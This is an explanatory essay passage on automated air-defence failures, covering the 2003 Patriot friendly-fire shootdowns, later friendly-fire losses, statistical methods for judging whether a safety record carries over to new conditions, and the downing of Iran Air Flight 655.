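People close to the system knew something was wrong. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home. Robert Riggs, a reporter who visited a Patriot command post, recalled that the system showed missiles that did not exist and labelled friendly aircraft as missiles (reproduced in the AI Incident Database). He also recalled that a Raytheon representative once burst in and shouted at the crew not to shoot (quoted in The Register, 2004).

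### The Tornado, 23 March

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning, local time. It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles.

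The Tornado's descent matched the profile that Patriot's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. The profile was very broad because it covered many different missiles from around the world. The inquiry concluded that it should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The battery then sent an IFF signal to the Tornado and got no reply. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the crew may have had no cockpit warning. Ground staff had checked the equipment before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it replied to any signal during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it, which the inquiry thought made the accident more likely.

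The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them on the screen and had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of what was in the air. They launched an interceptor, as their rules for self-defence allowed, and it killed both men in the Tornado.

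If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed. But the Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on how to recognise a false alarm. The pilot had followed the published route back to base, but the people who wrote the procedure had not accounted for the Patriot batteries' positions.

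### The F-16 and the F/A-18

A day or two later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. Ding dates this to 25 March, but the Associated Press (2003) dated what appears to be the same incident to Monday the 24th. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it, targeting its radar according to FlightGlobal (2004). Nobody was hurt. Ding counts this as one of three friendly-fire incidents (attacks on one's own or allied forces) in 12 Patriot engagements, or 25 per cent. Hawley counts two in 11. Hawley's count is better for judging Patriot's own shots, because in this incident the F-16 fired and Patriot did not.

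After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before the system engaged anything. They had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but they could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April this precaution failed in the following way, by Hawley's account:

1. Radar interference produced a false track, which looked to the system like an incoming ballistic missile.
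2. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted the batteries to prepare to fire.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher became ready, the system fired.
4. There was no ballistic missile to hit. The interceptors were of a new type, the PAC-3, which carries its own seeker for the last part of the flight, and the seeker found White's F/A-18 instead.

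White died near Karbala on his way back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The standby rule let people withhold approval, but they gave it through an order that sounded like mere preparation. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

US Central Command, which ran the war, published a summary in December 2004 that did not explain the source of the error. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the summary said two batteries had reported an Iraqi missile to the command centre. This must have looked like confirmation to the officer in charge, but if the two radars were interfering with each other, the reports were not independent. Ding explains that Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could create such "ghost tracks". Postol had proposed a similar explanation in 2005.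 He also suspected the interceptor's homing, because the interceptor had turned sharply away from where the supposed missile should have been. John Pike, a defence analyst, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together and had not trained for it.

### Which mode the batteries were in

Writers who cite these shootdowns often treat them as cases of a machine firing by itself. That description fits the F/A-18 fairly well, though accounts differ. Central Command's summary describes a command centre that ordered the battery to "launch status", which is compatible with Hawley's account because giving that order may have been all a person had to do. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* is harder to reconcile with his account because it describes an operator who fired after receiving approval, but it also mistakenly calls Patriot a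 Navy system. Hawley's version deserves more weight because he worked on the Army's follow-up and discussed the findings with the officer who had led its inquiry.

It is less clear which mode the battery that shot down the Tornado was in. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) say only that people "believed" the shootdowns happened in automatic mode. The Defense Science Board found that the operating protocol in the war was "largely automatic", and Hawley implies that batteries were already in automatic mode when commanders introduced the standby rule. The British summary doesn't name a mode, but it describes a crew that decided to engage and launched a missile, and it considers what would have happened if they had delayed firing. This sounds more like semi-automatic mode, in which the system doesn't fire until an operator acts. No source gives the mode of the battery that locked on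 to the F-16.

The word "autonomous" has added to the confusion. FlightGlobal (2004) wrote that the battery that hit the Tornado was in "autonomous mode", and the British inquiry listed autonomous operation among the causes. Both meant that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters, but a reader who knows the word from debates about AI weapons could easily conclude that nobody decided to fire.

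If the Patriot crew did have to authorise the shot at the Tornado, the case is a warning about human approval as well as automation. A person had a minute to think and approved the machine's error. The crew had little information to check the machine's label against, and their training gave them little reason to doubt it.

### Competing explanations

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory to help him understand how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment when its work consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

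Hawley summarised the team's answer in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Designers had automated every function they could and left operators to monitor the system, a job that people do badly. The crews showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Hawley does not much blame them, since they did what the Army had trained them to do. That training was mostly set drills, and the Army's board of inquiry thought Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited preparation.

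Supervision had become largely nominal. American rules called for "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, officials considered the rule met as long as somebody sat at the console. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Ding looks further back, to how the Army bought Patriot's software. Raytheon followed a "waterfall" process, in which the customer fixes the requirements at the start and the contractor then designs, builds and tests the product in sequence. Soldiers try it near the end, when major changes cost too much. Ding argues that this leaves soldiers with awkward controls, misses problems that appear only in real use, as at Dhahran, and makes known faults hard to repair. He quotes Hawley on an early Patriot interface: "An insect could land on it even and change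 the settings." The Army fielded the interface anyway because the money had already been spent. Operational tests had also revealed that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected this before 2003 or included it in the operators' training.

Hawley and Ding both criticise the waterfall process, and Ding draws heavily on Hawley's work, but they disagree about how much difference operator expertise could have made. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have done much better, because crews had so little time and information with which to overrule the computer. Hawley puts expertise near the centre of any solution.

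The details of the shootdowns give some support to each. The British inquiry found that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and a better-trained crew might have waited. But a narrower missile profile could have prevented the alarm, and even a skilled crew could not have provided one. An officer who remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode would not have ordered the launchers to ready on 2 April. Designers who had watched soldiers use the system under pressure might also have made readying the launchers and firing them separate steps.

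Ding's positive evidence is thinner than his evidence about failures. His main example of software developed with constant advice from users is Kessel Run's flight-planning tool, which the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The developers fixed an outage within 12 hours during the airlift. But the operation lasted only 17 days and the tool scheduled flights, so this example cannot show that the same method would make a missile battery safer. Ding acknowledges that the benefits come from one mission and that the consequences of a mishap were different. He also concedes that the ghost tracks fit a rival theory, Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", which holds that complex, fast-moving systems will sometimes fail through unforeseen combinations of events.

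The official inquiries found little individual fault. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported Central Command's conclusion that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. In White's case, Central Command found that people had violated procedures, but a spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted, as Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported. Hawley recalls that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because the officer could have aborted the interceptors in flight. He considered the recommendation unfair, since the evidence looked much clearer afterwards than it had at the time.

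The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. Besides the faulty IFF, it blamed weak links between Patriot and other air defence systems, which left a battery "very much alone". It also judged Patriot's displays, software and operating protocol a poor match for the war. The protocol was largely automatic and crews trusted it, which would have suited a heavy missile attack. This explanation bears most directly on the use of Patriot as a precedent, because it means the nine interceptions and the two shootdowns could both be typical of the same system. Predicting how Patriot would perform in another war would require estimating how many missiles and how many friendly aircraft to expect.

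### What the Army changed, and what Hawley would keep

After White's death the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission first, so the order effectively ended Patriot's role in the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, but if they had, people on the ground might have died because of the rule that protected friendly pilots.

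The Army later added a less drastic setting called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly consent to an engagement. It has the same effect as leaving the launchers on standby, without the drawback that proved fatal on 2 April. The Army also added oversight to its procedure for deciding whether to fire, and began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them how to check the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system is not always right.

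Other reforms stalled. Hawley's team helped design a course built around difficult cases and expert coaching, and it went well with soldiers from a working Patriot unit. Units could then acquire the training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team thought mattered more. Soldiers also kept moving to other posts before they had mastered the job. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training had not become much longer and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

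He nevertheless supports a high degree of automation for some battles. In a saturation attack, an enemy launches so many ballistic missiles at once that people could not keep up if they had to approve each shot. Operators who distrust the system and keep interfering with it could also let missiles through. Safeguard's approach may suit Patriot in those conditions, because they resemble the ones that approach was designed for. Hawley objects to using the automatic mode in other conditions without asking what has changed. He wants crews to build trust in the system through experience and to learn when that trust is warranted.

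The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder than this distinction suggests, because crews would face missiles and aircraft at the same time. Semi-automatic mode might then be too slow against the missiles, and automatic mode could endanger friendly aircraft. The Board recommended more operator control over major actions, better identification, and better links to other systems. Better identification and links would help in either mode.

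### Later losses in the Red Sea and Kuwait

Identification failed again on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at US ships, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The downed jet's two aviators survived.

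Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that Navy investigators found IFF equipment and Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share data, had been failing for weeks. A new team had just taken over in the ship's combat centre. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the team did not know about the IFF fault, so the returning jets appeared as unknown contacts, although other data should have shown they were friendly. The investigators also blamed poor joint training and a lack of cohesion across the carrier's group of ships, according to Janes. The captain decided to fire, which investigators called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. The loss is therefore good evidence of what crews do when identification equipment fails, but it is a poor guide to weapons that fire by themselves.

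In March 2026, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gave no cause and announced an investigation. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* summarised press reports that blamed a single Kuwaiti fighter, a claim Janes described as uncorroborated. No published investigation has established whether automation contributed.

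Within days, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the loss to the risks of AI in weapons, citing the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but acknowledged that the cause might never be known. The 2003 shootdowns are a good reason to ask whether a Patriot battery fired and in which mode, but they cannot settle either question. If a pilot in a Kuwaiti fighter shot down all three jets, the comparison with Patriot is mostly irrelevant.

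## Calculating whether a safety record carries over

Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 give three different failure rates, depending on the denominator. The rate was 18 per cent across the 11 engagements that Hawley counted in Armed Forces Journal, and one in 20,500 across the roughly 41,000 coalition flights. It was one in a million or lower across the millions of possible observations that the Defense Science Board mentioned.

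All three figures are correct. An officer deciding whether to believe an alarm needs to know how many of Patriot's engagements were mistakes, while a pilot about to fly past a battery cares more about the risk per flight. But if a critic quoted 18 per cent and a supporter quoted one in a million, a listener might not realise that both figures were based on the same two losses.

### The reference class problem

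Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, and the failure rate may be different in each. The Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down was a coalition aircraft, but it also had faulty identification equipment and was descending towards the battery. Its risk of being shot down looks tiny when estimated from all coalition flights, and much larger when estimated only from aircraft that could not identify themselves.

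The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but a narrower class that fits the case better also contains fewer examples, which makes its statistics less reliable. A class containing only the Tornado would have a failure rate of 100 per cent, based on one example.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects other accounts of probability as well as frequency-based ones like Reichenbach's. Even if probability is a degree of belief, someone who says they are "90 per cent confident" in a new weapon still has to decide which past weapons to base that confidence on.

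*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small for people who make many predictions at once, though the tools cannot solve it for an individual case. They help an insurer with a million drivers more than a government deciding whether to field one new weapon.

### The failure-rate formula

A more practical approach is to divide a system's work into situations. The overall failure rate is then a sum:

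F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₖfₖ

F is the overall failure rate, each p is the share of uses that fall into one situation, and each f is how often the system fails in that situation. The p values add up to 1, and together they describe the operating conditions. Engineers can lower the f values by improving the system, but the p values depend mostly on where and when people use it.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a simple example, using accuracy instead of failure. An image classifier recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. One tester shows it 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94 per cent. Another shows it 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 per cent. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so on a random sample of German pets the classifier would score 90.7 per cent. Neither tester made a mistake, and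 either could have found the German figure by reweighting their results for cats and dogs.

They could do this only because they had separate scores for cats and dogs. Suppose a customer knows only that the classifier scored 94 per cent on the first tester's pictures. The classifier could have got that score by recognising every cat and only 40 per cent of dogs, in which case it would score 46 per cent on the second tester's pictures. It could also have got it by recognising every dog and about 93 per cent of cats, in which case it would score 99 per cent. An overall record therefore shows the failure rate only for the mix of situations that produced it.

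Rare situations cause the most trouble, because testers have usually run few tests on them. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates the failure rate of a situation that has passed t tests as 1/(2 + t). After eight successful tests, the estimate is 10 per cent. If that situation makes up one use in 1,000, it adds only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. If the system moves to an environment where the situation makes up one use in ten, it adds a full percentage point, even though the software is the same. The method recalculates the risk whenever the environment changes, and testers can then lower it with more tests.

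### An illustrative example

An imaginary air defence system has a classifier that recognises 99 per cent of enemy missiles and mistakes one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. The system fires at everything it classifies as a missile. The table shows the expected results in two wars.

| War | Missiles | Friendly flights | Correct shots | Wrongful shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles only | 100 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
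| Mostly friendly aircraft | 9 | 41,000 | About 9 | About 4 |

The same software never shoots at friendly aircraft in the war with only missiles, but almost a third of its shots are wrongful in the other war. The perfect record in the first war isn't evidence that the system can recognize friendly aircraft, because there were none for it to misidentify.

The error rates in this example are invented, but the numbers of missiles and flights in the lower row are the Defense Science Board's figures for Iraq. For simplicity, the example gives the system one chance of error per flight, whereas Patriot had many. If Patriot had mistaken one observation in 10,000 for a missile and fired each time, it would have fired at friendly aircraft hundreds of times. It shot down two friendly aircraft even though its real error rate per observation must have been far lower than that.

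The formula also shows which improvements would help. In the lower row, raising the recognition of missiles from 99 to 100 per cent would make almost no difference, because only nine missiles arrive. Halving the errors on aircraft would save about two aircraft. An engineer who looked only at the record from the missile war would have no reason to reduce those errors.

People can also change the mix. The Board recommended safe return corridors, which are agreed routes that would help protect returning aircraft. If such corridors kept nine in ten flights out of the imaginary system's reach, the expected number of wrongful shots would fall from about four to 0.4 without any change to the classifier.

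A change of conditions can also make a system look better. In a war with 1,000 missiles and 100 friendly flights, the same classifier would make 990 correct shots and probably never hit a friendly aircraft. Rejecting it there because of its results in the crowded sky would be the same mistake as trusting it in the crowded sky because of its results against missiles.

### What small records show

In practice nobody knows the failure rates exactly, and short records give only rough estimates of them. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were mistaken. If each engagement was an independent trial with the same risk of being a mistake, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that risk runs from about 2 per cent to about 52 per cent. Both extremes are just about compatible with the record, since at a risk of 2 per cent, 11 engagements would include two or more mistakes only about one time in 40, and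 at 52 per cent they would include two or fewer about as rarely.

The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the engagements were neither independent nor alike. The batteries shared software and a poorly performing identification system, and commanders changed the firing procedure after the first shootdown. Even a thousand engagements would have given a precise figure only for wars with a similar ratio of missiles to friendly aircraft.

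A record with no failures is easy to overrate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, after a series of keyhole operations. They recommended assuming that if something has not happened in n cases, where n is more than about 30, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. After 300 operations with no deaths, a surgeon can be 95 per cent confident that the death rate is no higher than 1 per cent, but it could still be one in 200.

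The rule gives the highest failure rate at which a clean record would still be plausible. If each trial fails independently with probability f, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for f gives almost exactly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

In this rule, n counts only the occasions on which the failure could have happened. The imaginary system's hundred missiles provide no evidence about its errors on aircraft, because n is zero for that kind of error. If the system's owner wanted to expect no more than one wrongful shot in ten wars like the one with 41,000 friendly flights, the error rate could be no higher than one in 410,000 flights. Showing this from experience alone would take about 1.2 million flights without a mistake.

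### The limits of testing

Driverless cars are a useful example of the difficulty because good statistics exist on human drivers. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. By the rule of three, the answer is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

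This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also considered cars that really were 20 per cent safer than human drivers. The same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take some 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing this with 95 per cent confidence. Less serious failures are much easier to measure because they are more common. The fleet could show that its rate of reported injuries was no higher than that of human drivers by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take about two months.

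At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate about 200 times that of human drivers. Driverless fleets have since driven far more miles, so the obstacle wasn't permanent, but early in a technology's life, a record without deaths may be weak evidence about its death rate.

The benchmark also needs a reference class. Kalra and Paddock used the rate for all American driving because they were considering cars that could go anywhere a person can. They noted that a car able to drive itself only in some conditions would need a different human benchmark. If it drove only on dry motorways by day, comparing it with people who also drive in snow and at night would make it look safer than it is. The human death rate also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09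 in 2013.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a standard for airliners that allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. For that observer, the probability that the program will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion hours, the observer would have to see it run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on a single computer.

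An observer who has good reason to trust the program needs less testing. But if the aim is a million hours and the test lasts only 1,000, nearly all the confidence has to come from what the observer believed beforehand. A good record with similar products can supply some of it, so an argument from existing automation can legitimately help. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the new product may have some important feature that the old ones lacked. They asked whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building the software that turns a pilot's movements into movements of the wings and tail, and pointed out that nobody had a convincing way to measure such similarity.

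They were equally cautious about moving a single program from one setting to another. A program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and in 1993 engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict its reliability in another. For example, the Patriot timing error at Dhahran became lethal only when a crew left the computer running for too long.

This doesn't rule out very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, but people knew this only because they had used a great many switches for a long time. Not every system needs such reliability. If human surgeons often fail at some procedure, a moderately reliable robot could save lives.

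In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject and held that their basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible, but it was now doubtful whether the simulation could be trusted. They also objected to readers taking a fixed numerical limit from the earlier paper, since how much anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

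### What can justify a transfer

If every new use required its own full safety record, few useful machines would enter service. Other evidence can partly replace that record, and the best evidence is about why the old system worked.

*Across the Boundaries* (2008), by the philosopher Daniel Steel, examines a similar problem in applying findings from one population to another. Toxicologists test chemicals on animals to learn how they affect people, but the test is pointless if toxicologists must already know a chemical's effects on people before they can trust the result. Steel proposes tracing how the chemical causes harm in the animal, then comparing animals and people only at the steps where they are likely to differ in ways that matter. For example, aflatoxin, a poison made by mould on grain and nuts, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Evidence on how the liver processes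 the poison suggested that people are more like rats in the relevant respects, so the rats were the better guide.

If a navy replaced Phalanx with a laser but kept the radar and the rules for choosing targets, under the same method it would focus testing on what the laser changes, such as how it performs in haze and what the beam might hit behind the target. With Patriot, the step to compare was classification, and operational tests before 2003 had already provided the right evidence by showing that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles.

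A shared mechanism may still depend on surrounding conditions, which Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie call "support factors" in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). One of their examples is a project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers how to feed their children better. Child nutrition improved there, but a similar project in Bangladesh achieved much less. One explanation is that in many Bangladeshi households the mother did not control the food, because men bought it and her mother-in-law decided how to share it out. The lessons could have been equally good in both places. The surrounding conditions that keep Phalanx's wrong attacks rare are support factors too.

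Reasoning about mechanisms is harder for software than for bridges. An engineer who knows a bridge can carry ten tonnes can be fairly sure it will carry nine. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no such continuity, because its failures tend to come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. A program that copes with a hard case may fail on one that looks easier. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend keeping changes to trusted designs small and using simple safety systems that are separate from the main software. The record of a separate safety system can carry over even when the rest of the system is new, as long as it does the same job in similar conditions.

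*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to calculate how much such earlier evidence is worth. An assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that a car meets its safety goal. The method then uses the least favourable set of prior beliefs consistent with that statement, so that the car gets no credit for assumptions nobody has justified.

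Their formula can be applied to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Suppose the goal is a death rate one hundredth of the human one, and the assessor wants to be 95 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the car has reached the goal, about 69 million miles without a death are enough. At 50 per cent, the requirement is about 273 million, so the earlier evidence removes almost none of the required miles. The comparison is rough because the two methods define "confidence" slightly differently. A precedent can therefore shorten a new system's trials a great deal if it shows that the system is probably safe, but hardly at all if it leaves safety only as likely as not.

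Zhao and colleagues also extended the method to a car that moves to a new environment. The extended method can account for knowledge that the new roads are less demanding than the old ones. But the assessor has to supply that knowledge, because a record from the old roads cannot show how demanding the new ones are.

Staged use lets people collect the missing record gradually. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence accumulates. The rule of three can help people decide how fast to expand. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, so the next 1,000 similar uses should produce about one failure at most. If they produce none, the next stage can be slightly larger.

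A safety record carries over from one stage to the next only if the stages are similar and people notice the failures. Ten thousand safe flights over desert are little evidence that the first flight over a town will be safe, and if nobody checks what a drone hit, its record will look clean whatever it does. A peacetime trial also cannot include an enemy who studies the system to create situations in which it fails. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) lists such manipulation among the possible causes of mass friendly fire.

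The less harm a failure can do, the less evidence people need before trying a system. Scharre measures this harm by a system's "damage potential", the damage it could do before a person can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the task is in its surroundings and how long the correction takes. A driverless car has a higher damage potential in a crowded street than on a closed track. A weapon that must wait for approval after each shot can make one mistake before someone steps in, while one that needs no approval might repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition.

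This protection can fail when there are many weapons. If an army fields a thousand identical weapons, a fault in one is probably in all of them, and Scharre warns that they could fail at the same time. Even if each weapon were limited to a single shot, together they could fire a thousand wrongful shots. The army would need to limit how many it uses at once, or have a way to stop them all.

### Does every situation have to match?

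Supporters of a new system could reasonably object that no two battles, or even journeys to work, are identical. If a record counted only in exactly the same conditions, nobody could learn from experience, and even Phalanx's successes last year would be no reason to switch it on tomorrow.

The failure-rate formula requires classes of situations within which the failure rate stays roughly the same, but situations in a class can differ in other ways. A ship's paint colour doesn't affect how its gun selects targets, so grey and white ships don't need separate records. The number of airliners nearby, however, might make a large difference. Wiesbrock applies a similar idea to testing trained systems. Testers keep dividing situations into finer classes until the system can be assumed to perform uniformly within each one.

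As in law, a critic who points to a difference has to show that it matters, in this case by explaining how it could make the system fail more often. If the explanation is plausible, a supporter has to answer it with a test or other evidence beyond further successes in the old conditions.

A record can also carry over in part. Suppose 98 per cent of a system's new work is in situations where it is known to fail once in 1,000 times, and the other 2 per cent is in unfamiliar ones. If it never fails in the unfamiliar situations, its overall failure rate will be about 0.1 per cent. If it always fails in them, the rate will be about 2.1 per cent. Even the higher rate would be fine for a program that sorts holiday photographs. It would probably be far too high for a weapon, but the designers would know which situations to test.

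## Iran Air 655: one accident cited for and against automation

A high failure rate is not by itself a reason to reject a machine, because the people it would replace might do even worse. Some advocates of more automation use this comparison to argue that people are the weaker part of the system, so leaving more to the machine is safer.

The loss of Iran Air Flight 655 seems to support the argument for automation. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported a fighter diving towards the ship, but the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing the whole way.

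The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), from an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent and wrote that the ship's captain, Will Rogers, "might not have engaged" if Aegis had been his only source of information.

### Seven minutes during a gun battle

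Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant ships in the Gulf, and the US Navy was escorting tankers. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked an American frigate, USS Stark, in 1987, the Navy made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait to be fired on before defending their ships.

On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired near the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate closed in and opened fire at 06:43 Greenwich time. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force, and flew towards the battle. The events that followed are in Greenwich time:

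1. **06:47.** The ship's radar detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for anything coming from Iran.
2. **06:50.** Another operator reported a military identification signal and a possible F-14, an American-made fighter that Iran had acquired before its revolution. The ship had begun sending radio warnings, which the aircraft did not answer. One of the ship's guns jammed, and a hard turn to aim the other threw books and equipment off the desks in the room where the crew followed the fighting.
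3. **06:51.** The ship told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but said to warn it first. An officer jumped up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this.
4. **06:52.** The aircraft came within 20 miles. Rogers held fire, partly because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar.
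5. **06:53.** The tactical information coordinator, who relayed data about aircraft to the captain's team, began to report that the aircraft was losing height.
6. **06:54.** Rogers turned the firing key. The first missile left 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that, eight miles from the ship.

Rogers had known of the aircraft as a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire.

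The report of a military signal was a mistake. Flight 655's transponder, which answers identification signals, sent only a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The operator saw a military Mode II code on an instrument that picks up replies from a chosen distance. He had set it to the distance of Bandar Abbas when the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so he could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there.

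The same operator checked a list of airline flights and did not find a match. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, attributes this partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones, and Flight 655's departure 27 minutes late. Rogers also noticed that the aircraft was more than three miles from the centre of its air corridor. The corridor was 20 miles wide, but he too was arguing from precedent, based on the small sample of airliners he had seen in his five or six weeks in the Gulf, which had kept to the middle and flown higher.

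### What Aegis did and what people decided

Aegis detected the aircraft, measured its position, height and speed, sent signals to its transponder, and shared the results with other ships, but it did not identify the aircraft. In an endorsement published with the US Department of Defense report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to recognise types of aircraft, and that deciding the type was still a matter for human judgement.

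People assigned the labels, sent the warnings, chose the weapon and decided to fire. They even struggled to make the system fire. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar, while the officer who had to authorise it kept giving the wrong response to a prompt to select a weapon. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was in automatic mode but had a "hold fire" setting on, and the other was out of order.

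The differences between the recordings and the crew's accounts were large.

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Height at 15 miles | 11,000 feet, climbing | 11,000 feet (one operator) or 7,700 feet (another) |
| Height at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | Between 6,000 and 10,000 feet; several recalled a descent |
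| Speed around launch | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |

The officer advising Rogers on air defence could have checked the aircraft's height on the console in front of him. He told the inquiry he had realised that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these people and thought them reliable.

Senior officers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this one piece of information would have settled the matter. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked, and the crew would still have treated it as a possible enemy without the F-14 report. If Crowe was right, Rogers might well have fired even with every number read correctly. That would greatly weaken the case for automation, because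 the fault would lie in the rules for judging a threat, and someone would have to write those rules for a machine too.

### The judgement on USS Sides

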